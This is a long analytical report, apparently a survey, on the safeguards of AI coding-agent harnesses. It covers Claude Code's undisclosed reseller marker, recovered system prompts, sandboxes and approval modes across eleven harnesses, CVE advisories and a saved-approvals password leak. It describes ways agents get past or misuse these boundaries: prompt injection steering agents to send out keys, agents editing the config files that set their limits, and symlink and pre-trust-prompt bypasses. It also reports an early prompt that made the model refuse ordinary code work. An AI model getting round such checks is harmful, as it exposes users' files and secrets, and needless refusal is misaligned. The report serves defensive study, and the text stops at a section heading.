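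*偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not dispute the technical findings or explain why it had kept the function secret. A week after the discovery, the company had still not published a detailed account, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026). The marker was already in use in April, so it could not have been a response to the US government's 12 June decision suspending foreign nationals' access to the models, which Malwarebytes suggests as a possible cause.

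The design fits the purpose Shihipar gave. A reseller's server sits between the user and Anthropic and can delete a labelled field that reports its presence, but it is less likely to correct the punctuation of a date. Thereallo accepted that Anthropic had reason to look for resellers, but argued that the company could have used an explicit, documented field and announced it in the release notes. That would have been fairer to users, though it would have caught only the more careless resellers.

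The hidden version had a similar weakness. Thereallo and LegitMichel777 both pointed out that a capable adversary could easily avoid it, so its usefulness depended on adversaries not discovering it. Thereallo thought the feature therefore mostly penalised developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups, who had no reason to disguise them. That is probably true of the period after the marker was discovered, but before then, resellers who did not know about it had no reason to avoid it either.

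Anthropic has not said what it did with the marks. It might have counted them, or used them to choose accounts for closer review. The marker was in place throughout the period of the alleged Alibaba campaign, but no public information connects it to the evidence behind that accusation.

Anthropic openly discloses a different kind of marking in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which says that models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 will support machine-readable marking and describes the method's limitations. Those marks identify text as AI-generated, whereas the hidden marker classified the user's connection.

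### Removal and reaction

Shihipar said that the next day's release would remove the marker completely. Anthropic's release notes for *v2.1.197*, dated 30 June, mention only a new model. The notes for *v2.1.198*, published late on 1 July, list 33 changes, including one to what a double-click selects, but not the removal of the marker. Anthropic's summary of that week's releases also omits it. According to The Decoder, the notes for version 2.1.91 had not mentioned the marker's introduction.

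Version 2.1.198 is the version most likely to have removed the marker. Chinese reports dated the promised release to 1 or 2 July, and 2.1.198 appeared when it was already 2 July in China. Without an official entry, administrators who need to know which versions contained the marker have to rely on outsiders who inspected them.

Anthropic soon lost users over the discovery. *Alibaba to ban Claude Code in workplace over alleged backdoor risks* (Baptista and Pan, 2026) reported on 3 July that Alibaba would bar employees from using the program at work from 10 July. Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) adds that Alibaba had put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software.

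"Backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a system, but the published code doesn't give anyone access to the user's computer. Alibaba was also in open dispute with Anthropic, which had accused it of distillation in the letter reported nine days earlier, and one of Alibaba's domains was on the marker's list. LegitMichel777 made the security argument more persuasively, saying that Claude Code can read a user's files and run commands, so a developer willing to hide a harmless signal in it could also hide something dangerous.

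Anthropic has since made some related behaviour easier to see and control. On 3 November, it added a named field for custom addresses to the monitoring data that Claude Code can export through OpenTelemetry, a common standard. The field may not replace the marker, because organisations usually collect this data for themselves, but it shows that the harness can report a custom address openly.

Three days later Anthropic added a setting that stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags, leaving each one at its built-in default. This would limit a function like the decoy tools, but not the marker, which did not depend on a flag in the code that Thereallo published. The setting also has a drawback in auto mode. If Anthropic's server cannot check an action, Claude Code now asks the user or refuses, and no longer falls back on its own classifier unless the user changes another setting.

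### Published and recovered system prompts

Outsiders had been recovering Claude Code's prompts since at least 2025. In *cchistory*, Zechner (2025) compared versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.67 and built a website that adds each new release. Even this record would probably have missed the marker, because a prompt recorded while Claude Code uses Anthropic's own address contains the ordinary date.

Some developers publish their prompts. The programmer Simon Willison found the main prompt and the sub-agent prompt of Grok Build, a coding harness from xAI, in its open source code. A prompt published with its source code is more reliable than a recovered one, because readers have the developer's own file and can see how the surrounding code uses it. But xAI had released the whole program in a single commit, so Willison could not see how any of it had developed. Zechner's collection does show when the wording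 changed across dozens of versions, but it doesn't show the reasons for the changes.

The recovered prompts show that Anthropic revised its safety instructions considerably within a few months. An early version told the model to refuse to write or explain code that someone might use maliciously, even if the user said it was for education. It also told the model to judge from file names whether a project looked malicious before starting work. Anthropic replaced this with an instruction to help only with defensive security, and permitted vulnerability explanations and detection rules. Zechner found that Claude then no longer refused to modify harmless low-level code, although this was one user's experience, not a controlled comparison.

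Anthropic also removed an instruction to explain any complicated shell command before running it, whose stated purpose was "to make sure the user understands". Zechner suspected that the company wanted to reduce the load on its servers. The change affects approval prompts, because a person who doesn't understand a command cannot usefully approve it. Anthropic also removed an instruction for the model to clean up its temporary files. Zechner supposed that the model had been deleting things it should have kept, so this change may have made the tool safer.

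Zechner found that Claude Code used a separate prompt to have a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, identify the opening part of a shell command. The harness then compared that part with the commands the user had allowed. If Haiku detected another command hidden inside, the harness required the user's approval. A user who allowed a command might reasonably have expected a fixed text comparison, but the result depended partly on a model's judgement. This describes Claude Code in August 2025, well before the version that leaked.

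Prompt changes do not always appear in official release notes. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) compares that version with the previous one and reports revised instructions on handling personal data, which Anthropic's notes for the version do not mention. Such a revision could strengthen or weaken a protection, and users who rely on the official notes would not know to check.

Recovered prompts cannot explain everything the model does. For example, Claude kept objecting when Zechner tried to change a project's licence. He suspected a rule on Anthropic's servers, but the model's training could have had the same effect. Prompts recorded from customers' copies also exclude anything Anthropic sends only in staff builds, so they could not have revealed the undercover instruction. If the servers add decoy tools after a request leaves the user's machine, a recording made on that machine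 will not contain them.

### Undisclosed functions and failed safeguards

Claude Code contradicted Anthropic's documentation when it asked for permission to run a command that a deny rule should have blocked. Adversa AI could test the documented behavior by running a forbidden command. The hidden marker worked as its developers intended and contradicted no comparable statement, so users had nothing to test unless they already suspected it existed. Investigators can often find a failed safeguard by observing what the product does, but they usually have to inspect the program or its traffic to find an undisclosed function.

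The remedies also differ. A developer can repair a deny rule so that it gives users the protection it described, but has to decide whether to announce an undisclosed function, make it optional or remove it. That decision depends largely on whether the function would still work if people knew about it. Frustration logging and the removal of code names from public contributions would both work almost as well after an announcement, so there was little justification for keeping either secret. Decoy tools can be disclosed if some of their details stay secret, but the marker depended on people not knowing it existed, so Anthropic could not warn legitimate gateway users without also warning resellers.

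A failed deny rule casts doubt on that rule and perhaps on similar ones, but a hidden function makes it harder to assume that the documentation covers everything important. Thereallo wrote that the marker "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Retesting can show whether a developer has repaired a rule, but any new release could contain another hidden function. Malwarebytes advises developers who think they may be targets to record which versions they run in sensitive environments and to inspect complete requests in a test environment. Few individual users could do this for a program that Anthropic updates several times a week.

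## Open-source harnesses compared

The source code of Codex and most other harnesses in this section is public, so anyone can check their safeguards against their documentation without waiting for a leak. The broadest study of this code, by Barbaste and colleagues, shows that developers disagree about which protections a harness needs. OpenAI built sandboxes for three operating systems into Codex, while Pi's developers built none and explain why. The published descriptions of both harnesses largely match their code.

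### Eleven harnesses at fixed versions

Barbaste and colleagues chose one harness from each of four companies that sell language models: Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral AI's Mistral Vibe. The other seven are the open-source projects OpenHands, Aider, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes, Pi, OpenCode and OpenClaw. Unlike the others, OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people reach through messaging services, and it passes coding work on to other agents. They wanted a range of design philosophies, levels of maturity and market positions, so their counts apply only to these eleven systems.

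The comparison uses one fixed version of each system, such as Codex 0.144.1 and Pi 0.80.6, and divides each harness into the same seven subsystems. Anyone can download the same versions to check a claim, except for claims about Claude Code, which are based on the leaked source.

Eight of the systems had appeared in an April edition of the study, which compares the copies kept from then with the July releases. The only Claude Code source available for the study was still the March snapshot, so the source code comparison covers at most seven systems.

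The authors read the code but did not measure how well the safeguards work in use.

### How Codex handles a command

Codex has the most extensive sandboxing in the study, and Barbaste and colleagues describe its safeguards as four layers. The first is a set of policy rules. Each rule names the opening words of a command and makes Codex allow it, ask about it or forbid it. A rule can also include test cases, which are commands it should or should not cover. For example, a rule allowing `git status` can list `git push` as a command it should not cover. Codex checks these cases when it loads the rule file, so it can catch a rule that is broader than its author intended before the rule takes effect, but only if the author included a test case that reveals the mistake.

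Hooks are the second layer and can also allow or block an action. OpenAI took the names of the events that trigger hooks almost word for word from Claude Code.

If an action still needs approval, Codex asks the user by default. Since late April 2026, users have been able to choose auto-review instead, in which a second model decides. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that users previously had to choose between frequent approval prompts and a full-access mode with little oversight. Vaughan (2026), in *Running Codex Safely*, lists four risks the reviewer looks for: sending data out, searching for credentials, permanently weakening security, and taking destructive actions.

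Codex gives this reviewer a shortened transcript and the exact action, and requires a verdict in a fixed format. If the reviewer takes too long or returns a malformed verdict, Codex refuses the action. This protects users when the reviewer fails to give a valid verdict, but not when it mistakenly approves an action. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, after a refusal Codex instructs the working model to find a materially safer approach or to stop and ask the user. The model may not follow that instruction, but another attempt to cross the same boundary would need approval again.

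The fourth layer is the sandbox. Codex uses Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS and restricted process tokens on Windows to run programs with less access than the user has. Codex also keeps a project's version-control folder and its own configuration folder read-only, even inside a folder where the agent may write. Otherwise an agent might loosen its limits by editing the files that set them.

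In ordinary use, the sandbox comes earlier than its last place in the numbering suggests. The agent works inside it and requests approval to go beyond it. An approval therefore often lets one action out of the sandbox, which makes a wrong approval dangerous. OpenAI calls auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because turning it on does not add writable folders or open the network. That is correct about the settings, but the reviewer still decides individual exceptions to them.

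Shi's *Codex Source Dive (V)* gives a similar account from an independent reading of the code. Policy rules classify the command, an approval policy determines whether a person must review it, and the sandbox limits what it can reach.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex's network access is off by default and that the operating system enforces its local sandbox. The code supports this description. Users can turn off both protections, and the setting names make the consequences fairly clear. According to OpenAI, the `danger-full-access` mode removes the file and network limits, and the `never` approval policy turns off approval prompts.

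OpenAI restricts its own staff more tightly. The part of its internal configuration published in *Running Codex safely* rules out full-access mode, turns on auto-review and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Vaughan shows customers how to copy these settings. Claude Code customers could not do the same with Anthropic's stricter command parser, which Anthropic reportedly enabled only in some internal builds.

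### Approval modes, risk ratings and forbidden commands

Gemini CLI offers four approval modes. In plan mode, the agent can only read, and the user has to approve its plan before it can start work. In the default mode, the user has to approve each tool call. A third mode approves edits automatically but still requires the user's approval for shell commands. The fourth, called YOLO ("you only live once"), approves everything automatically and is meant only for automated scripts. Choosing a mode is simpler than writing policy rules but gives less precise control, because one choice covers many different commands.

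Gemini CLI has sandboxes for the same three operating systems as Codex, but Google needed less code because it relied more on software that the operating system already provides. Before running each command, Gemini CLI removes environment variables that look like passwords or access tokens, so a hostile program finds fewer secrets to steal.

OpenHands rates the risk of each action as low, medium, high or unknown, and can combine ratings from several sources. The model rates its own action, and an outside service can rate it too. Two fixed checks look for dangerous patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. OpenHands uses the worst of these ratings, and if a check breaks, it counts as a high-risk rating.

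The model's own rating is the least trustworthy of these, because hostile text that has misled the model may also lead it to rate the action as safe. Taking the worst rating prevents the model from cancelling a warning from a fixed check. The warning's effect still depends on the user's confirmation policy. If the user chooses the policy of never asking, a high-risk rating presumably stops nothing. OpenHands can also run the agent's work in a container, which limits the damage if the ratings are wrong.

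Hermes, from Nous Research, blocks commands that match any of twelve patterns, even when the user has turned approvals off. These patterns cover acts such as erasing a disk or shutting down the machine. Hermes reads the setting that turns approvals off only once, at startup, so that hostile text cannot change it during a session. A longer list of 47 patterns covers other dangerous commands, and Hermes undoes common disguises before checking a command against that list.

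The short list sensibly guards against disasters no user wants, but it does little against data theft, because a command that copies private files to a stranger can look like ordinary work. Hermes tries to stop some of these attacks earlier by scanning instruction files for signs of prompt injection and refusing to load any that match.

Hermes has no sandbox of its own, but users can run its commands in an outside environment, such as a Docker container or a remote machine. When commands run in a container, Hermes skips its checks for dangerous ones, presumably because the container limits the damage. It still runs the checks if the user has connected a host folder to the container.

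### Permission rules without a sandbox

Barbaste and colleagues found no operating-system sandbox in Mistral Vibe, OpenCode or OpenClaw. For these three, the finding comes from a single study.

Mistral Vibe relies on detailed permissions. It checks each tool call against the tool's settings, patterns for commands and files, the user's hooks and any rules added during the session. If these do not determine whether the call is allowed, it asks the user. It runs common read-only commands without asking, but asks before writing to a file that usually holds passwords, whichever agent profile is active.

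Mistral's security page for its hosted web version describes a sandbox that the company deletes at the end of each session. The study found nothing equivalent in the command-line program. Both products may match their descriptions, but a user who moved from the web version to the command-line program could easily assume that it also has a sandbox.

OpenCode allows most actions inside the project by default. It asks the user for approval when a command reaches outside the project, when the agent tries to read a file of passwords, and when the model makes the same call three times in a row. It parses each command, so if a user permanently allows a `git commit`, the permission covers later commits but not all git commands. When several rules match, OpenCode follows the last one, so a later permission can override an earlier ban. Claude Code checks its blocking rules first, so the same rules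 could have different effects in the two programs.

OpenCode also contains the clearest mismatch that Barbaste and colleagues report. According to the description that the model receives, the editing tool will fail if the model has not read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks which files the model has read. The description may still lead the model to read before editing, but it is not evidence of a working check. The word "sandbox" in OpenCode's code is also misleading, because it refers to separate working copies of a project, which do not limit what a program can access.

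OpenClaw's safeguards mainly control who may give it instructions, which makes sense for an assistant that receives messages from more than twenty services. It requires approval before accepting a new contact, limits how often each sender can make requests, and gives connections different levels of authority. It also asks for approval before certain browser and plugin actions. These safeguards don't restrict a harmful program once OpenClaw has started it on the user's machine.

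### Anthropic's reusable sandbox

In October 2025, Anthropic open-sourced the sandbox runtime that Claude Code uses. The runtime uses Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS to limit which folders a program can change. It sends network traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows connections only to approved domains.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send private keys to an attacker, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

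Anthropic also claims that with sandboxing even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated", which is too strong. A hijacked agent could still damage files in the working folder. The file limit, as Anthropic describes it, prevents the agent from changing files outside that folder but may not prevent it from reading them. If the agent could read private keys, only the proxy would stop it from sending them out, and it might be able to send them through a domain the user had approved.

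Other developers can reuse the runtime, as Pi's developers do in an optional extension. The runtime's code does not show when Claude Code puts a command inside the boundary, because Anthropic has not released the code that determines this.

### Pi's argument against a built-in sandbox

Mario Zechner, who also compiled the record of Claude Code's prompts, created Pi as a deliberately small harness. *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025) describes how Pi can read any file and run any command that its user can, with no permission checks. Zechner argues that an agent that can read private data, run code and use the network will always have some way to send that data out. He says that cutting off the network would prevent this but make the agent "mostly useless", and that an agent could get around a list of approved domains. He therefore calls the security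 measures in other harnesses "mostly security theater", and adds that everybody turns approvals off anyway to get work done.

Codex is a counterexample to part of this argument. It starts without network access and prompts the user when a task needs it, and OpenAI's staff work with a restricted set of destinations. A sandbox can still prevent an agent from deleting files elsewhere on the computer even if, as Zechner rightly says, stolen data can leave through an approved domain. His criticism applies better to approval prompts, since Anthropic's own figures show that users accept nearly all of them.

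Barbaste and colleagues quote another reason from Pi's documentation: a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". One of Pi's own optional extensions, the original sample sandbox, could cause this misunderstanding. The developer of a later package in Pi's directory points out that it covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading and changing files run inside Pi and bypass the sandbox. Someone who installed an extension described as a sandbox would probably expect it to cover those tools too.

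Claude Code's sandbox has the same limit, but its permission rules cover the file tools. A developer who adds a partial sandbox to Pi has no second mechanism to cover them. Users might misunderstand what a partial sandbox protects, but that is a better reason to label it carefully than to leave it out. Restricting shell commands would stop some damage even if a few users overestimated the protection.

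According to Pi's security page, what stays protected depends on how the user runs the program. If a user starts Pi directly, only what the user's account cannot access is safe. If all of Pi runs inside a container or virtual machine, the host's files stay out of reach unless the user exposes them. The page describes this setup as "usually the strongest practical option". Users can also run Pi outside and isolate only its built-in tools, but Pi itself and tools from other extensions then remain unrestricted, according to Pi's isolation guide.

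Pi's developers also offer Gondolin, a small virtual machine for running an agent's code. Its threat model treats that code as potentially hostile and aims to protect the host's secrets, network and files. It assumes the host program that controls the virtual machine is trustworthy, so Gondolin would not help if that program caused the harm.

Pi has one built-in gate, called project trust. When a folder contains extensions or settings that could change how Pi works, Pi prompts the user before loading them. Automated runs that cannot show the prompt skip them unless the user has decided otherwise in advance. The security page states that project trust does not limit what the agent's tools can do, although the name could suggest broader protection. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md load even if the user refuses trust. The page also discloses a small gap: Pi reads one project setting, the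 location for session files, before it prompts the user.

According to the same page, the developers generally do not treat prompt injection or the lack of a sandbox as vulnerabilities unless a report shows access that the user did not already have. This is consistent with the rest of the description, and it means that if an agent reads a hostile web page and then deletes a user's files, the developers have usually not committed to fixing the flaw that allowed it.

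### Accurate descriptions of weak protection

The table compares published statements about six harnesses with their code. The statement for Hermes comes from the documentation of its approval code, and the one for OpenCode is the tool description that the model receives.

| Harness | Published statement | What the code does | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The operating system enforces a sandbox, and network access starts off | Runs sandboxes on Linux, macOS and Windows | Sandbox on; the user reviews exceptions |
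| Claude Code | The sandbox fully isolates a successful prompt injection | Sandboxes shell commands but not the built-in file tools | Sandbox off |
| Pi | Pi has no built-in sandbox and does not ask before every tool call | Runs tools with the user's own access | No limits on tools; Pi asks before loading a project's extensions |
| Hermes | "config.yaml IS the security policy" | Checks commands against lists; relies on outside environments for isolation | On the user's own machine, twelve patterns stay blocked even with approvals off |
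| Mistral Vibe | The hosted version uses a sandbox that Mistral deletes after the session | Has permission checks but no sandbox in the command-line version | Common read-only commands run; the harness asks about actions that its rules leave open |
| OpenCode | Editing fails if the model has not read the file | Does not check whether the model has read it | Most actions inside the project run without a question |

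Pi offers the least protection of the six harnesses, but its description is one of the most accurate, so its stated and implemented safeguards differ very little. Its users still need protection and have to supply it themselves.

In *A Pi setup with permission, sandbox, and auto-review*, ptgamr explains that running Pi in a container becomes awkward when the project itself needs Docker or other services on the host machine. The post instead combines separate extensions for permission rules, a sandbox and an automatic reviewer. This setup is closer to Codex, but the user has to check that the extensions work together, and check again whenever one changes.

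An accurate description also helps only the people who read it. OpenClaw uses the Pi agent framework (Willison, 2026), but someone who installs OpenClaw as a personal assistant may never open Pi's security page, or even know that Pi is involved. Unless OpenClaw's developers pass the warning on, that user may be surprised by a limitation that Pi's developers disclosed.

### What public history adds

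A public repository also shows when a safeguard changed. In April, Mistral Vibe's plan mode relied on the prompt alone to keep the agent from making changes. By July, the code enforced a limit, letting the agent write only to plan files. A user comparing feature lists would not have noticed the difference, because the mode kept its name.

Developers have also loosened rules. In April, Mistral used Vibe's prompt to instruct the model never to commit, which means saving a change to a project's history. By July, Mistral had deleted this rule and added instructions for how the model should commit and sign its work. The changelog lists this as "Loosened the no-git-commit constraint". OpenAI's newest Codex prompts do not mention commits. None of the prompts in the study permits the agent to push changes to a shared server on its own initiative, which would be much harder to undo than a commit.

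*Codex CLI Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) also reports that OpenAI deprecated one of Codex's approval policies in favour of clearer options. The old policy paused only when the agent ran into an error, so a harmful command that succeeded would not have triggered an approval request. Users who know the date of the change can work out which of their older sessions ran with that weakness.

Barbaste and colleagues conclude that developers are moving rules of behaviour from prompts into configuration, where the harness can enforce them. Mistral Vibe's plan mode supports this conclusion, but their evidence about commits does not. Codex briefly had a commit-related setting, which they report was no longer in use by July. The commit rule disappeared from the prompt, and no enforced limit replaced it.

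Pi has reversed its position on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Zechner wrote in November 2025 that Pi would never support MCP, and the July study still found no support for it, but Pi's current security page lists MCP connections among the things a trusted project can load. Users who chose Pi partly because it lacked MCP now have another route by which outside code can reach their agent. Agent Safehouse's *Pi Coding Agent* (2026), an outside analysis from February, names the exact revision it examined, so readers can tell that its findings predate the change.

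Google is replacing Gemini CLI with a closed successor, so its users may soon depend on outside records similar to Zechner's collection of Claude Code prompts.

Parts of a harness can stay hidden even when its code is open. Codex downloads its prompts from OpenAI's servers and uses the copy in the program only as a fallback, so OpenAI can change the instructions without releasing a new version. Mistral selects prompts from a server and tests different ones on different users. In both cases the repository shows how the harness obtains its instructions, but not necessarily which ones a particular user received. The amount of code also makes changes hard to spot. Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million between the April and July snapshots, and a change can be public without anyone outside the company reading it.

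### Errors in reading source code

Barbaste and colleagues made mistakes in their April edition even though most of the code was public. They presented Codex's policy rules in TOML, a common settings format, but the rules had always used Starlark, a small programming language. They also wrote that Mistral Vibe applied edits whose text only approximately matched the file. On a second reading, they found that the code used approximate matches only to suggest corrections in error messages.

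Another error in the April edition was overlooking a memory plugin that was already in the OpenClaw release it covered. This was corrected in July, but the same kind of oversight could affect the finding that OpenClaw has no sandbox. The finding about Pi is better supported because Pi's developers confirm the absence.

Some of the July revisions had other causes. The April edition contrasted Claude Code's approval classifier with Codex, which it described as having none. OpenAI released auto-review only in late April, so that statement may have been correct for the version examined. The April edition also inferred that size and sandboxing went together, because its two largest harnesses were the two with sandboxes on all three operating systems. Hermes and OpenCode, added in July, are of comparable size and have no sandbox of their own. The April reading of the code was correct, but the inference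 was drawn from too few systems.

The July edition still contains contradictions. It says that a setting now governs whether Codex commits changes, but elsewhere reports that the setting is unused. It also says that every April prompt that mentioned git forbade commits unless the user requested them, but then says that OpenHands had been teaching its model how to commit since before April.

The authors disclose that they used Claude Code, one of the systems under study, to help analyse the source and draft the paper, and say they verified the findings against the code. Readers can repeat that check for ten of the eleven harnesses by downloading the versions the study names. They cannot do so for Claude Code from any official release, so errors about it are harder for outsiders to find.

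## Vulnerability reports and incident investigations

People who read a harness's source code can misinterpret it, as the corrections to the eleven-harness study show. A security advisory leaves less room for such errors because it is a public notice in which the developer confirms a vulnerability, often after an outside researcher reports it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published advisories about boundaries that failed in their harnesses, most of which describe ordinary bugs. Two investigations from 2026 cover other kinds of problems. One concerns a Claude Code feature that put users' passwords into public projects, and the other concerns OpenAI's failure to keep its evaluation agents apart.

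### What an advisory shows

An advisory usually has an identifier from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. It briefly describes the fault and lists the affected versions and the first repaired version. A fault normally counts as a vulnerability only if it breaches a boundary that the product should maintain, so the description also indicates what that boundary is. Readers can check whether the documentation promises that boundary and see which versions failed to maintain it.

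GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), an entry in a public advisory database, reports that Claude Code ignored symbolic links when it checked deny rules before version 1.0.120. If a user had denied access to a file but Claude Code could reach a link to it, the agent could still access the file. Anthropic's settings documentation said users could use these rules to "exclude sensitive files from Claude Code access". The documentation warned that an agent could get around patterns for shell commands, but its entry on deny rules had no similar warning about files.

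The advisory dates from 3 October 2025, credits an outside researcher and rates the fault as medium severity, 6.5 out of 10. Users with automatic updates received the fix, and Anthropic advised everyone else to update. The older versions lacked the protection for links that Anthropic's May 2026 documentation describes.

The advisory omits the date of the original report, so outsiders can't calculate how long the repair took. It also doesn't indicate whether anyone exploited the fault. Several databases may carry the same advisory, but they often repeat the developer's description and so add little independent confirmation.

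### Settings that acted before the user agreed

Claude Code prompts users to confirm that they trust a folder before it starts work there. A project can contain settings, including hooks and connections to outside tools, that can run programs on the user's computer. Someone who downloads a stranger's project to look at it would expect nothing in it to run until they agree.

Anthropic writes that three of the vulnerability reports it received between mid-2025 and January 2026 described failures of this boundary. In each, Claude Code processed something from the folder before the user had answered the question. Anthropic says it fixed all three by delaying that processing until the user had accepted.

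Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe three such faults that their company, Check Point, reported. In the first, the researchers accepted the trust prompt. They read in it that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected to be asked again before any command ran, but a command from the project's settings ran immediately.

The second fault was more serious, because a project's command could run before the user answered the trust question. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) notes that an attack required the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the fixed version as 1.0.111 and the severity as 8.7 out of 10.

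The third fault let a hostile project obtain the user's API key, the secret code that identifies an account to Anthropic's servers, before the user had answered. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that someone who stole the key could reach files the victim's colleagues had stored in a shared workspace.

Anthropic's three cases may not be the same as Check Point's. Anthropic describes a hook that ran before the trust question, while the hook in Check Point's first case ran after the user had accepted. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, Anthropic fixed that case with a clearer warning, not by postponing anything. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records another failure before the trust question and credits Benjamin Faller of the security company Redguard, among others. Anthropic may have counted that failure instead of Check Point's first case. If so, this boundary failed in at least four ways in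 about half a year.

### A comparable fault in Codex

OpenAI's sandbox for Codex limits where the agent can write, normally to the folder in which the user started the session. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) describes a fault in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 that could make Codex treat a folder chosen by the model as the writable area, even if it lay outside the user's folder. The operating system enforced the sandbox, but Codex could give it the wrong boundary.

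The ban on network access still worked. An agent that escaped the folder limit could damage files elsewhere on the computer, but it could not use the same fault to send them out. This supports Anthropic's argument that a sandbox needs separate limits on files and networks.

OpenAI fixed the fault in Codex version 0.39.0 by basing the boundary on where the user started the session. It told users of older versions to update immediately and released a separate fix for its code-editor extension. The advisory links to the change in Codex's public code, so anyone can examine the repair. The Claude Code advisory on linked files has no such link, so outsiders would have to test the program or inspect the installed version to check the repair.

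The table compares the six faults. Only Check Point published the dates it reported its findings, so the time from report to fix is public for three of the six.

| Harness and fault | What users could expect | What went wrong | Time from report to fix | How users learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59829 | A deny rule protects a file | The rule missed links to the file | Not public | Advisory; automatic update |
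| Claude Code, Check Point's first report | Claude Code asks before running a command | A project's command ran without its own question | 36 days | New warning in the product; advisory 3 days after the fix |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | Nothing in a project runs before the user trusts it | A project's command ran too early | 19 days | Automatic update; advisory 11 days after the fix |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-65099 | The same | Settings for another program took effect too early | Not public | Advisory; automatic update |
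| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | A project cannot obtain secrets before the user trusts it | An API key could leave too early | 61 days | Automatic update; advisory 24 days after the fix |
| Codex, CVE-2025-59532 | The agent writes only in the user's chosen folder | The model's output could move the boundary | Not public | Advisory telling users to update immediately |

Check Point waited until 25 February 2026 to publish its full account, about two months after the last of the three faults it found had been fixed. Most users had received the fixes by then, so they could learn what had gone wrong without attackers exploiting the faults first.

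### Saved approvals that contained passwords

When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code saves these approvals in a local settings file inside the project, according to Anthropic's documentation. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) reports that Claude Code sometimes saves a general pattern but often saves the entire command. If the command contains a password, Claude Code saves that too, in plain text.

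The software security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for these files and found 104,185 copies, as Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports. Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret. Together they held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords and 23 keys to Amazon's cloud services. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) dates the findings to 5 November 2026.

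Apiiro found another 1,160 secrets in older versions of projects, shared settings files and saved conversations with agents. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives this figure but mistakenly describes the 1,122 files as secrets. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, a total reached by adding 1,160 to 1,379, not to 1,122.

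Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, so some may have been harmless by the time it found them. One company it notified confirmed that its key had been live. The 1.1% applies only to files already in a public repository, so it is not an estimate of how many Claude Code users exposed a password.

The risk seems to grow as people use the feature. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Apiiro examined 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saved the full command by default. Apiiro saw the same behaviour with newer Claude models, which suggests that the harness is the cause.

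Anthropic had built a safeguard against publishing the file. When Claude Code first creates the file in a repository, it adds the file to the list of those ignored by Git, the program that records a project's history. But this list applies only to one user on one computer and isn't shared with the project. It also has no effect on a file already in the project's history.

Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, responded on Hacker News that Claude Code automatically excludes the file, "so in this case the files were manually created and checked in". Apiiro's evidence suggests that explanation is incomplete. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a commit crediting Claude as co-author had changed the file. A person may have added the file first, since Git keeps recording changes to a file once it has been committed. Even so, Claude Code seems to have helped publish later versions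 in many of these projects.

Cherny also recommended auto mode, which relies less on saved rules, and secret scanners, which search code for passwords. A commenter pointed out that Claude Code can still save a sensitive command when auto mode asks about it, which Cherny called a "good catch". Scanners would help, but TechSpot reports that two widely used ones both missed 215 of the secrets. Cherny said Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the problem, including basic secret scanning in Claude Code.

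Users had been warning Anthropic about the problem for over a year. One filed a bug report on 11 August 2025, and an automated program closed it in January 2026 after 60 days without activity. According to Apiiro, users filed three more reports, and Anthropic did not reply to any of the four.

Another public warning came in April, when SecurityBrief's *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (2026) reported that Check Point researchers had found the same settings file in packages on npm, the registry through which Claude Code's own source had leaked. bdtechtalks, in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, credits the work to the security company Lakera. The scan covered about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428 of them. Live credentials were in 33 of those files, or about one in 13, a much higher rate than Apiiro found on GitHub. One possible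 reason is that developers have to exclude the file from a package separately, so Anthropic's Git safeguard may not have helped them.

Anthropic took at most 61 days to fix each of the three earlier faults that Check Point reported, but was still considering what to do about saved passwords almost 15 months after the first bug report. The way people reported the problems may explain much of the difference. Check Point, a security research group, contacted Anthropic directly, while users reported the password problem in a public bug tracker that automatically closed inactive reports. Anthropic may also have seen the password problem as a user's mistake rather than a vulnerability.

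### OpenAI's evaluation agents

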